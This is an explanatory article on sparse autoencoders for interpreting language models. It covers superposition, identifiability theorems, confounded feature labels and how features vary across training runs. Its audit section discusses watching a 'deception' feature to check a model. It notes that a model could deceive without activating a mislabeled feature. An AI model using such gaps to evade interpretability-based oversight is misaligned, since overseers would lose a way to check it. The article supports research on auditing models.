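# Non-unique sparse autoencoder features and interpretability illusions caused by confounds

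## What sparse autoencoders do and what a unique decomposition would be

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers then look at the inputs on which each direction is active, give it a name such as "legal text" or "Arabic script", and use the named directions to explain how the larger network produces its outputs. One problem is that a second training run on the same network can produce a different list. Another is that researchers can give a direction the wrong name if some other property, such as a particular word or page layout, occurred alongside the named one in every example they looked at.

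### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector between layers has 512 numbers.

The simplest way to interpret such a vector is to look at one number (one neuron) at a time and see which inputs make it large. This often works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

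One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space with 512 dimensions can contain only 512 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can contain far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each of several thousand properties its own direction, with some interference: when one property is present, there is also slight activity along the directions for others. If each property is rare, few of them occur together and the interference does little harm. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained one to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles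 and dropped the other three. When the properties were rare, it stored extra ones, with some interference.

It is less certain that large language models do the same. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on for only one kind, the model predicts that kind perfectly and guesses among three options for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.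 So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that a tidy set of underlying directions exists.

### The equations

SAE researchers mostly assume that such a set exists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) openly assume that each activation vector is a combination of a few vectors from a large unknown collection, the ground-truth features. The experimenter knows these features in a synthetic test, having generated the data from them, but can only assume they exist in a real model.

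The SAE tries to recover them in two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned matrices, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries of the code to zero. The columns $d_i$ of the decoder matrix form the dictionary. A feature is one unit of the SAE, made up of the direction $d_i$ that it writes and the encoder's rule for when it fires and how strongly. The code is usually much longer than the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and did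 most of their analysis on a run with 4,096 features.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a loss small. In its original form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the code's entries (their L1 norm), which penalizes using many features or using them strongly. Increasing the coefficient $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer features but reconstruct its input less accurately. Training also usually holds every $d_i$ at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its code entries and lengthening its directions to compensate, without making the code any sparser.

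SAEs differ mainly in how they force the code to be sparse:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty to push many of the others down to zero.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation vector and zeroes the rest.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activation vectors, $k$ per vector on average, so one vector can have more active features than another.
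- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature.

The L1 penalty is known to cause shrinkage, which means it lowers the strength of features that are present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured this by re-fitting the feature strengths after training. The strengths rose by 22.5% in an L1 SAE and changed by −0.05% in a TopK SAE.

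Two numbers summarise how well an SAE has done. L0 is the count of active features on an input, usually averaged over many inputs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector. Neither number depends on what the features are. Two SAEs can have the same L0 and the same explained variance and hold different dictionaries.

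### From a feature to a label

A trained SAE produces thousands of unlabeled directions, called features. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and look for what those passages share. There are too many features to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the description, called an automated label. Cunningham and colleagues used a scoring method that has since become common. A language model is given only the label and predicts how strongly the feature will fire on other samples of text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The first five features in one of their SAEs scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, which shows that a specific label can still predict a feature's activity only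 weakly.

The last step is to intervene on a feature and measure how the model's output changes. Researchers can set the feature to zero (ablation), hold it at a high value (steering), or swap in its value from a different input (activation patching).

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied most of these tests to a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, as the label would suggest. However, 98% of the tokens on which the feature fired strongly were in Arabic script, compared with 25% of those on which it was barely active. Looking only at the strongest examples would therefore overstate how well the label fits. Bricken and colleagues chose this feature because a computer can recognise Arabic script from the characters alone. No test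 this simple exists for "deception" or "reasoning", so wrong labels are harder to catch there.

### Three claims about the same features

When someone says that an SAE has "found the model's features", the sentence can carry any of these claims:

- Training the SAE again gives the same features.
- The features match the ground truth.
- The model itself uses the features to produce its outputs.

Something is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Statistical identifiability means that independent training runs give matching results. Structural identifiability means that those results match some unobserved truth about how the data arose.

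For an SAE, "only one answer" needs a small allowance. The order of the features is arbitrary, since feature 12 in one run may be feature 3,051 in the next. So is their scale, as *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) points out: doubling a direction and halving its strength leaves the product $z_i d_i$ unchanged. A dictionary is therefore identifiable if any two solutions differ only in the order and scale of their features. (Holding every direction at length one settles the scale. SAEs that allow negative strengths have a free choice of sign as well.)

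Researchers can measure agreement between runs on a real model because they don't need to know the true features to do so. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the stability of a feature as the probability that it reappears in an independently trained SAE, counting two features as the same if their directions are close enough. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights.

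For two SAEs to agree, their codes must match as well as their dictionary directions. As an invented example, suppose the dictionary has three directions in a plane: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and the diagonal $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation vector $(2, 1)$ equals $2d_1 + d_2$, but it also equals $d_1 + \sqrt{2}\,d_3$. Both codes reconstruct the vector perfectly with two features, but the features are different. An L1 penalty would favor the second code, whose total strength is 2.41 against 3 for the first. This makes the choice consistent, but the vector may well have arisen from the first combination. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well while turning on different features for a share of the inputs. The paper therefore defines an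 SAE as identifiable only if both the dictionary and the codes can be recovered within a small tolerance.

They also describe run-to-run agreement as a prerequisite for matching the ground truth. If two runs disagree, at most one of them can be right. Agreement does not show that the features are correct, however, because a training method with a built-in bias can produce the same wrong features on every run.

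An SAE feature can point in nearly the same direction as a ground-truth feature and still not fire when that feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested this on synthetic data, where the ground-truth features were known. The usual check is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, and a common threshold for a match is 0.90. In a degraded SAE, up to 77% of the features that passed never fired when the ground-truth feature was present, so intervening on them did nothing. In a well-trained SAE, the figure was 9%. Some of these inert features had a similarity of almost exactly 1. The lower figure is encouraging about good training, but the ground-truth features of a real model are unknown, so researchers can't use them to identify the inert ones.

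The remaining claim is that the model uses the features. An SAE is trained only on activation vectors, which can carry information that no later layer uses. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their features could in theory reflect patterns in the text and play no part in the network's function, and they ran the ablations to rule this out. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also holds that a causal claim about a feature requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues split the test into three parts: removing the feature should remove the behaviour (necessity), activating the feature alone should produce it (sufficiency), and the effect should match the label and nothing else (specificity). A feature could pass all three tests and still belong to just one of several workable decompositions of the same activity, so evidence that the model uses a feature does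 not show that the decomposition is unique.

### Confounds

A confound is a property that occurs with the concept in the test data and could explain the result instead. Suppose a feature activates on fifty court rulings but not on fifty short stories, and a researcher labels it "legal text". Every ruling has numbered paragraphs and none of the stories do, so the feature may respond to the numbering. Testing a ruling without numbers or a numbered shopping list would help distinguish these explanations, but adding more rulings and stories of the same kind would not. If the label is wrong, it is an interpretability illusion, an explanation that passes the usual checks but misdescribes what the feature responds to or does.

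Before most SAE research, Olah (2023) warned in *Interpretability Dreams* that anyone who looks inside a network for evidence of a plausible idea will tend to find some, because so much of the computation correlates with it. His example is an image classifier that detects snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and dog heads in the next. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property, will find a "dog head detector" in the earlier layer by combining the snout, fur and eye detectors. Olah's remedy was to work from the bottom up, starting with features and the connections between them. SAEs were a way to do that, but their feature labels also come from examples, so the labels can contain the same kind of error.

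### Why this matters for audits

Much of the interest in SAEs comes from AI safety. If a feature really tracked deception, an auditor could watch it while a model answered questions, without having to take the answers at face value. In 2022 and 2023, some researchers hoped for more. Olah wanted to support claims such as "a model will never lie", and thought that a complete set of features might help, because researchers could cover all of the model's behaviour by going through the list. He called the idea vague and highly speculative. Elhage and colleagues had sketched a possible check. They expected any capable model to represent deception, if only because deception exists in the world, so the aim would be to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, meaning the subsets of a network's components and connections that produce particular behaviours.

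A plan like this depends on all three claims and on accurate labels. If another training run would have produced a different list of features, the absence of a worrying feature from this list is weak evidence that the model lacks it. If the feature labeled "deception" actually responds to the word "lie", a model can deceive in other words without activating the feature.

By January 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team had reported on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it kept finding interpretable features but saw no clear evidence that they were the "true" ones or that it had found them all. An Alignment Forum essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, later questioned the assumptions behind going through every feature, and judged strong versions of those assumptions probably false and many weaker versions probably true. In 2026, Barez and colleagues advised treating a sparse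 autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition among several possible ones.

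## The conditions under which sparsity makes a dictionary unique

Suppose two concepts have directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ at right angles, and that they always occur together in varying amounts. One input might be $3e_1 + e_2$. An SAE could learn the separate dictionary $\{e_1, e_2\}$, but it could also learn the mixed dictionary $\{e_1+e_2,\ e_1-e_2\}$, because

$$3e_1 + 1e_2 = 2(e_1+e_2) + 1(e_1-e_2)$$

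Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly with two active features. More inputs of this kind would not help, since each one is another tie. (If $e_2$ is the stronger concept, the mixed dictionary needs a negative strength on $e_1-e_2$.)

An input containing only $e_1$ needs one feature in the separate dictionary but two in the mixed one, since $e_1 = \tfrac12(e_1+e_2) + \tfrac12(e_1-e_2)$. Sparsity can therefore favour the right dictionary, but only if one concept sometimes appears without the other in the data.

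How the SAE enforces sparsity also matters. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ can use two features for $e_1$ alone, so that input does not distinguish the separate dictionary from the mixed one. An input such as $e_1+e_3$, where $e_3$ is a third concept with its own feature, does distinguish them, because it takes two features in the separate dictionary and three in the mixed one. With unit-length directions, $3e_1+e_2$ has an L1 penalty of 4 in the separate dictionary and 4.24 in the mixed one, but $3e_1+2e_2$ has penalties of 5 and 4.24. If the two concepts usually have similar strengths, the L1 penalty favours the mixed dictionary.

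### When a dictionary allows only one code

Even with the dictionary fixed, an activation vector may have several sparse codes, like $(2, 1)$ in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. The spark condition rules this out. Write $D$ for the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions. It satisfies the condition at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ active features each,

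$$Dz = Dz' \implies z = z'$$

A set of directions is linearly dependent if one of them is a weighted sum of the others, and the spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest such set. Codes with at most $k$ active features are unique exactly when the spark exceeds $2k$. If two different codes of this kind gave the same vector, their difference would give zero using at most $2k$ directions, so those directions would be linearly dependent. The dictionary of three directions in a plane has spark 3, so codes with one active feature are unique but codes with two are not.

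The condition is fairly mild. In $N$ dimensions, directions drawn at random almost surely have the largest possible spark, $N+1$, so any $k$ up to $N/2$ satisfies it. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has activation vectors of 768 numbers, and researchers often train SAEs on it with $k$ around 40, well below the limit of 384. But the condition doesn't measure how close directions are to being dependent. Two nearly identical directions count as independent, even though a tiny reconstruction error is enough to confuse them.

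Sometimes the activation vector doesn't contain enough information to recover the original concept strengths. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* with three concepts in two dimensions, the second and third pointing in opposite directions. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the vector $(0.5, 0.2)$, from which the SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. They present this as a failure of the SAE, but the recovered code produces the same vector with fewer active features, so any method that prefers sparse codes would return it.

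Cui and colleagues also analyze a simplified SAE with no offsets and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They prove that its best solution is unique and correct in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input contains more than one concept. The result holds if the SAE has exactly as many features as the ground truth and no two ground-truth directions have a positive dot product.

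### When the data allow only one dictionary

Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that sparse data can determine the dictionary as well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt their theorem to SAEs. For a dictionary of $m$ features with at most $k$ active at once, there is a "witness set" of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

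codes with the following property. Take any dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, and the activation vectors it produces from these codes. If another dictionary satisfies the condition and reproduces those vectors exactly, using at most $k$ features each, then it is the same dictionary up to the order and scale (including sign) of its features.

For $m=16$ and $k=3$, there are 560 ways to choose three features, so the witness set has $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ codes, or 1,680 for each choice. A rival dictionary also has 560 choices of three features, so by the pigeonhole principle, at least three of the 1,680 vectors from one original choice must be assigned to the same rival choice. Three sufficiently varied vectors determine a three-dimensional subspace, so the two choices must span the same subspace. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the formula gives more than $10^{194}$ codes,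 which no training set could contain.

Song and colleagues list conditions under which the theorem covers a TopK SAE. One is exact sparsity, which holds by construction. The SAE must also have almost no reconstruction error on data that include a witness set, and its encoder must recover a code from the vector the decoder produces from it. They show that an SAE that does this for every sparse code also satisfies the spark condition. If two different codes gave the same vector, the encoder would have to return both codes for one input, which is impossible.

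Researchers can measure reconstruction error and round-trip error, at least approximately, but they cannot check the witness set because it concerns the codes that generated the data, which nobody observes in a real model.

In practice, far fewer samples than the theorem requires can be enough. Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions, generated 50,000 samples with three active features each, and trained SAEs with 16 features. They paired learned features one-to-one with ground-truth features and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. TopK SAEs scored 0.97. Standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, peaked at 0.72 during training and ended at 0.63. A score of 0.63 is a weak match, because 16 directions in eight dimensions always include some close pairs, and even unrelated dictionaries would score well above zero.

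The TopK SAE had an easy task, since it had the right dictionary size and the right $k$. In further tests by Song and colleagues, a wrong value of $k$ in either direction lowered both recovery and agreement between runs. The wrong dictionary size also caused problems:

- With 160 SAE features for 80 ground-truth features, the match to the ground truth was 0.95 but the match between runs was only 0.77. The SAEs learned several near-copies of the same ground-truth feature, so there were many good dictionaries to choose from.
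- With 80 SAE features for 800 ground-truth features, the two scores were 0.75 and 0.60.

They then made some concepts much more common than others, as words are in natural text. The SAEs used a disproportionate share of their features for common concepts and recovered rare ones poorly. In a test with 400,000 ground-truth features and only 1,000 SAE features, the features that fired more often also matched better between runs.

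Agreement between runs can improve without any gain in accuracy. Song and colleagues divided 800 ground-truth features into 100 groups and let only members of the same group occur together. The match between runs rose from 0.621 without groups to 0.665 with them, while the match to the ground truth stayed near 0.74.

### When both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique

The theorem from Nelson and colleagues that a fixed dictionary can allow different codes rests on an explicit construction. Take two directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ and add two more in the same plane:

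$$\frac{e_1+\kappa e_2}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}}, \qquad \frac{\kappa e_1+e_2}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}}, \qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

Either pair can represent every vector in the plane, so an encoder can switch from one to the other without changing the reconstruction. But in the full construction, all the dictionary's directions lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. The theorem does not establish whether SAEs learn such dictionaries.

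To rule them out, the paper turns to the restricted isometry property, a stricter and graded relative of the spark condition. It requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse code $z$. In words, decoding a sparse code must roughly preserve its length. With $\delta=0$, every small group of directions is exactly at right angles. If the inequality holds with $\delta<1$ for codes of up to $2k$ features, no such code can decode to zero, so the spark condition follows. A small $\delta$ also leaves a margin for reconstruction error, which the spark condition does not.

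Checking the property directly is hopeless, because there are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 features out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that covers only combinations in the data. For two inputs, it requires the inequality to hold for the group $S$ of features active on either one. They score a group by

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{j\in S,\, j\neq i} (d_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

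which is the average total overlap between a feature and the others in its group. They can also add this score to the training loss to push overlapping directions apart. A low score is encouraging but does not prove that the condition holds, because it averages over the group while the condition depends on the worst case.

Their main theorem concerns two SAEs trained on the same data. It concludes that both the dictionaries and the codes match, up to order and sign, within an error that shrinks to zero as reconstruction becomes perfect. The main assumptions are:

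- Both SAEs satisfy the approximate condition with some $\delta<1$.
- For each feature, there are two inputs on which it is the only active feature in common.
- Within each observed group of active features, the strengths vary in all $k$ dimensions.
- The activation vectors have bounded length.
- The reconstruction error on every input is below a certain bound.

In the proof, each group of $k$ active features spans a subspace of activation space. Since both SAEs reconstruct the same inputs well, each subspace of one SAE must lie close to a subspace of the other. Two subspaces that share a single feature meet in a line, and that line gives the feature's direction in both SAEs. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ always occur together, any two subspaces that share $e_1$ also share $e_2$. They meet in a plane, and the data don't determine which line in that plane is the direction of $e_1$, which explains the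 tie in the opening example.

For 40 active features, the proof requires an error below $10^{-30}$ times the length of the longest activation vector. This bound relies on worst-case constants, and a sharper proof might relax it a great deal. As it stands, the theorem describes what happens as the error approaches zero and gives no useful estimate for an SAE with an ordinary error.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that the proof needs strengths to vary among inputs that share an active group in both SAEs, which the original assumption about varied strengths did not ensure. They repaired the proof with a stronger assumption. Lean has checked the matching of patches and the final error bounds, but not the step that derives enough variation from the data distribution.

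### Why a simple encoder falls short

These theorems assume that the encoder finds the right code. A standard SAE encoder is linear except for the step that sets most entries to zero, so it computes each feature's strength without accounting for which other features are active.

This makes an exact round trip impossible when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active. To return the right strengths for every pair of features, each row of the encoder matrix would need a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with every other feature's direction. A space of 768 dimensions allows at most 768 such rows, but a dictionary of 4,096 features needs 4,096. The round-trip condition in the theorem for TopK SAEs can therefore hold only approximately for this kind of encoder.

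Nelson and colleagues measured how much this matters. They generated noiseless data in 768 dimensions from 4,096 directions, which were either random or clustered, with positive and negative strengths. They compared four SAEs:

- TopK, the ordinary version, allows only positive strengths.
- AbsTopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths in absolute value, so they can be negative.
- iSAE adds the penalty on overlapping directions to AbsTopK.
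- iSAE-ME also replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. At each step it uses its current code to correct its estimate.

The table below compares independent runs. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the dictionaries. The search column shows the same measure when orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the codes from the learned dictionary. This slower algorithm adds one direction at a time and refits the strengths after each addition.

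| Directions | SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary match | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Random | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Random | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
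| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

The AbsTopK result on random directions is the clearest evidence that the encoder is the bottleneck. The two dictionaries nearly matched, and the search algorithm found mostly the same codes from both, but the SAEs' own encoders agreed on fewer than half of the active features. The five-step encoder almost closed the gap. Ordinary TopK performed poorly, partly because the test did not suit it. TopK needs two opposite features to represent a concept that can be positive or negative.

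The evidence for the overlap penalty is weaker. On clustered directions, the penalty cut the overlap score from 0.229 to 0.095 and modestly improved agreement between runs. But iSAE-ME, whose runs agreed best, had an overlap score of 0.230, so low overlap cannot be the main reason for its success. The five-step encoder's results also did not carry over to activations from Pythia-160M, where it improved reconstruction but made runs agree less.

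### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

Nearly all of these conditions include low reconstruction error, which guarantees little by itself. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses SAEs and related methods when concepts are so rare that the loss can be approximated using only inputs with a single concept. It proves that this approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE perfectly reconstructs each concept's direction in isolation. If the SAE has more features than there are concepts, many solutions meet this requirement, and some contain none of the ground-truth features.

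A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how an SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without learning the underlying concepts. Suppose the concepts are the orthogonal unit vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the SAE has three features with decoder directions $e_1+e_2$, $e_1-e_2$ and $e_2-e_1$. Its encoder takes half the dot product of the input with each direction and sets negative values to zero. Given $e_1$, it activates $e_1+e_2$ and $e_1-e_2$ at strength ½ each, which sum to $e_1$. Given $e_2$, it activates $e_1+e_2$ and $e_2-e_1$ at the same strength, which sum to $e_2$. The reconstruction error is zero for both inputs, yet every feature is at least 45 degrees away from both concepts.

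This solution activates two features on an input that contains one concept, which a TopK SAE with $k=1$ cannot do. With only one active feature, a perfect reconstruction must point along that feature's direction, so the dictionary would have to contain both concepts' directions. The result is therefore a warning about SAEs whose sparsity limit is looser than the data's true sparsity, and nobody knows the true sparsity of a real model's activations.

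Even if the best solution is correct, training may not reach it. Tang and colleagues describe an SAE with two features for two concepts, where one feature fires for both concepts and the other never fires. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder, without changing which feature fires for which concept, cannot reduce the error. They prove that such "partial minima" exist for a wide range of mixed features. Training usually adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so it may not get stuck at a partial minimum.

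Tang and colleagues' own synthetic benchmark gives a more hopeful picture of TopK. It has 1,000 ground-truth features in 768 dimensions, and each SAE has 16,000 features. TopK recovered 84.9% of the ground-truth features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, BatchTopK recovered 84.8%, and the ReLU SAE recovered none. The ReLU SAE's average best match was 0.205, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. The benchmark does not test the theorem directly, because each concept appears in about 1% of inputs, ten times the theorem's limit. Tang and colleagues raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6% by fixing some SAE features to ground-truth directions, which must be known in advance.

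### A training method that provably recovers the features

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proves that the right features are identifiable under certain conditions and that a particular training method finds them. For identifiability, each input must contain only a few concepts, each concept must have a reasonable strength when present, and the concepts' directions must be nearly at right angles. Also, for every pair of concepts, among the inputs that contain one, the share that also contain the other must be well below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of concepts. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and explains the data then either has the same directions or splits some of them into finer pieces.

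The training method starts each SAE unit at a random direction and gives it a fixed negative offset, so it fires only on inputs fairly close to that direction. Each step moves the unit towards a weighted sum of the inputs on which it fires. A unit that starts slightly closer to one concept fires more on inputs containing that concept, moves towards it, and then responds to it even more strongly. The paper proves that after a fixed number of steps, every concept has at least one unit pointing almost exactly in its direction.

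The proof assumes, for simplicity, that concept directions are random, that concepts occur about equally often, and that each unit learns independently of the others. The last assumption makes the required SAE very large. With three equally strong concepts per input, the width condition requires roughly $n^3$ units, or about 17 million for 256 concepts. The theorem does not cover what the surplus units represent, so it guarantees that the dictionary contains the right features but not that the whole dictionary is unique.

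In simulations, where units did interact, 2,048 units were enough to recover 256 concepts in 48 dimensions. As the theory predicted, recovery fell sharply when co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%.

### Which assumptions hold for real activations

Language doesn't seem to satisfy the co-occurrence limit. For a million concepts the limit would be 0.1%, but nearly every passage about poodles is also about dogs. The assumption that concepts occur about equally often also looks wrong. Song and colleagues counted tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text, and found a few very common tokens and many rare ones.

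Reconstruction is also far from perfect. In the experiments by Nelson and colleagues, a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activation vectors scaled to length one. No one can say how much of this error comes from a poor encoder, too few features, or structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture.

Other assumptions are impossible to check because they concern the ground truth: how many features there are, how many are active on each input, and whether the activation vectors come from a sparse sum of fixed directions at all. The conditions in Nelson and colleagues' theorem are easier to test, since most concern the codes and directions that the SAEs produce. But the theorem guarantees only that two SAEs agree, not that they match the ground truth.

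All these theorems give sufficient conditions, so an SAE that violates them may still be reproducible. In the 16-feature test, 50,000 samples were enough, although the theorem's guarantee requires 940,800 codes. On Pythia-160M, where several of the assumptions fail, Song and colleagues measured an average match of about 0.80 between TopK runs.

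## How random initialisation changes the features, and how training can reduce this

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M that differed only in their random seeds. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only 42% of the features in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 features shared 30% of their features.

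These figures seem to conflict with the average match of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues measured on Pythia-160M, but part of the difference comes from how the two groups count matches.

### Pairing up the features

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so researchers first have to work out which feature in one run corresponds to which in the other:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every direction in the first SAE and every direction in the second.
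2. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does this without trying every pairing.
3. Count the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.85 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Both A1 and A2 are most similar to B1, but only one of them can be matched to it. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because this gives a total similarity of 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the other pairing.

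A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features counted as "shared" can still differ a fair amount. But a match this close is very unlikely to occur by chance, because in 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter version, running the pairing once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The average similarity was 0.72 where the two pairings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed.

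A method that takes less compute matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, even if several features share the same neighbour. Using it barely changed Paulo and Belrose's figures. The choice of method can matter when an SAE contains many near-copies of a feature, because every copy can then match the same counterpart.

Researchers also summarise the pairs in different ways. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers side by side: the average similarity, the share of features above 0.7, and the share that passes the strict encoder-and-decoder test. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how far such numbers can diverge. They compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, both on the open model Gemma-2-2B. The average similarity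 was 0.454, and the encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% passed the strict test. (This comparison varies the amount of data and says nothing directly about seeds.)

Checking that the seeds differ is also worthwhile. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another group found good matches between SAEs from adjacent layers.

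### Features that do not come back

To test whether every feature would have a counterpart given more than two runs, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data much better than one that falls to zero.

Many of the unmatched features had good labels. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to use each label to distinguish 100 passages on which the feature fired from 100 on which it didn't. The average accuracy was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Features that appeared in more runs tended to score higher, but a substantial fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One feature, labelled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865. Its closest available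 partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about single characters inside longer words. This example shows that one training run can miss an interpretable feature that another finds, but Paulo and Belrose picked it for its contrast, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures this more finely, with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older open model. Each had 16,384 features, 64 of them active on each token. For feature $i$ in one SAE, the estimated reappearance probability is

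$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

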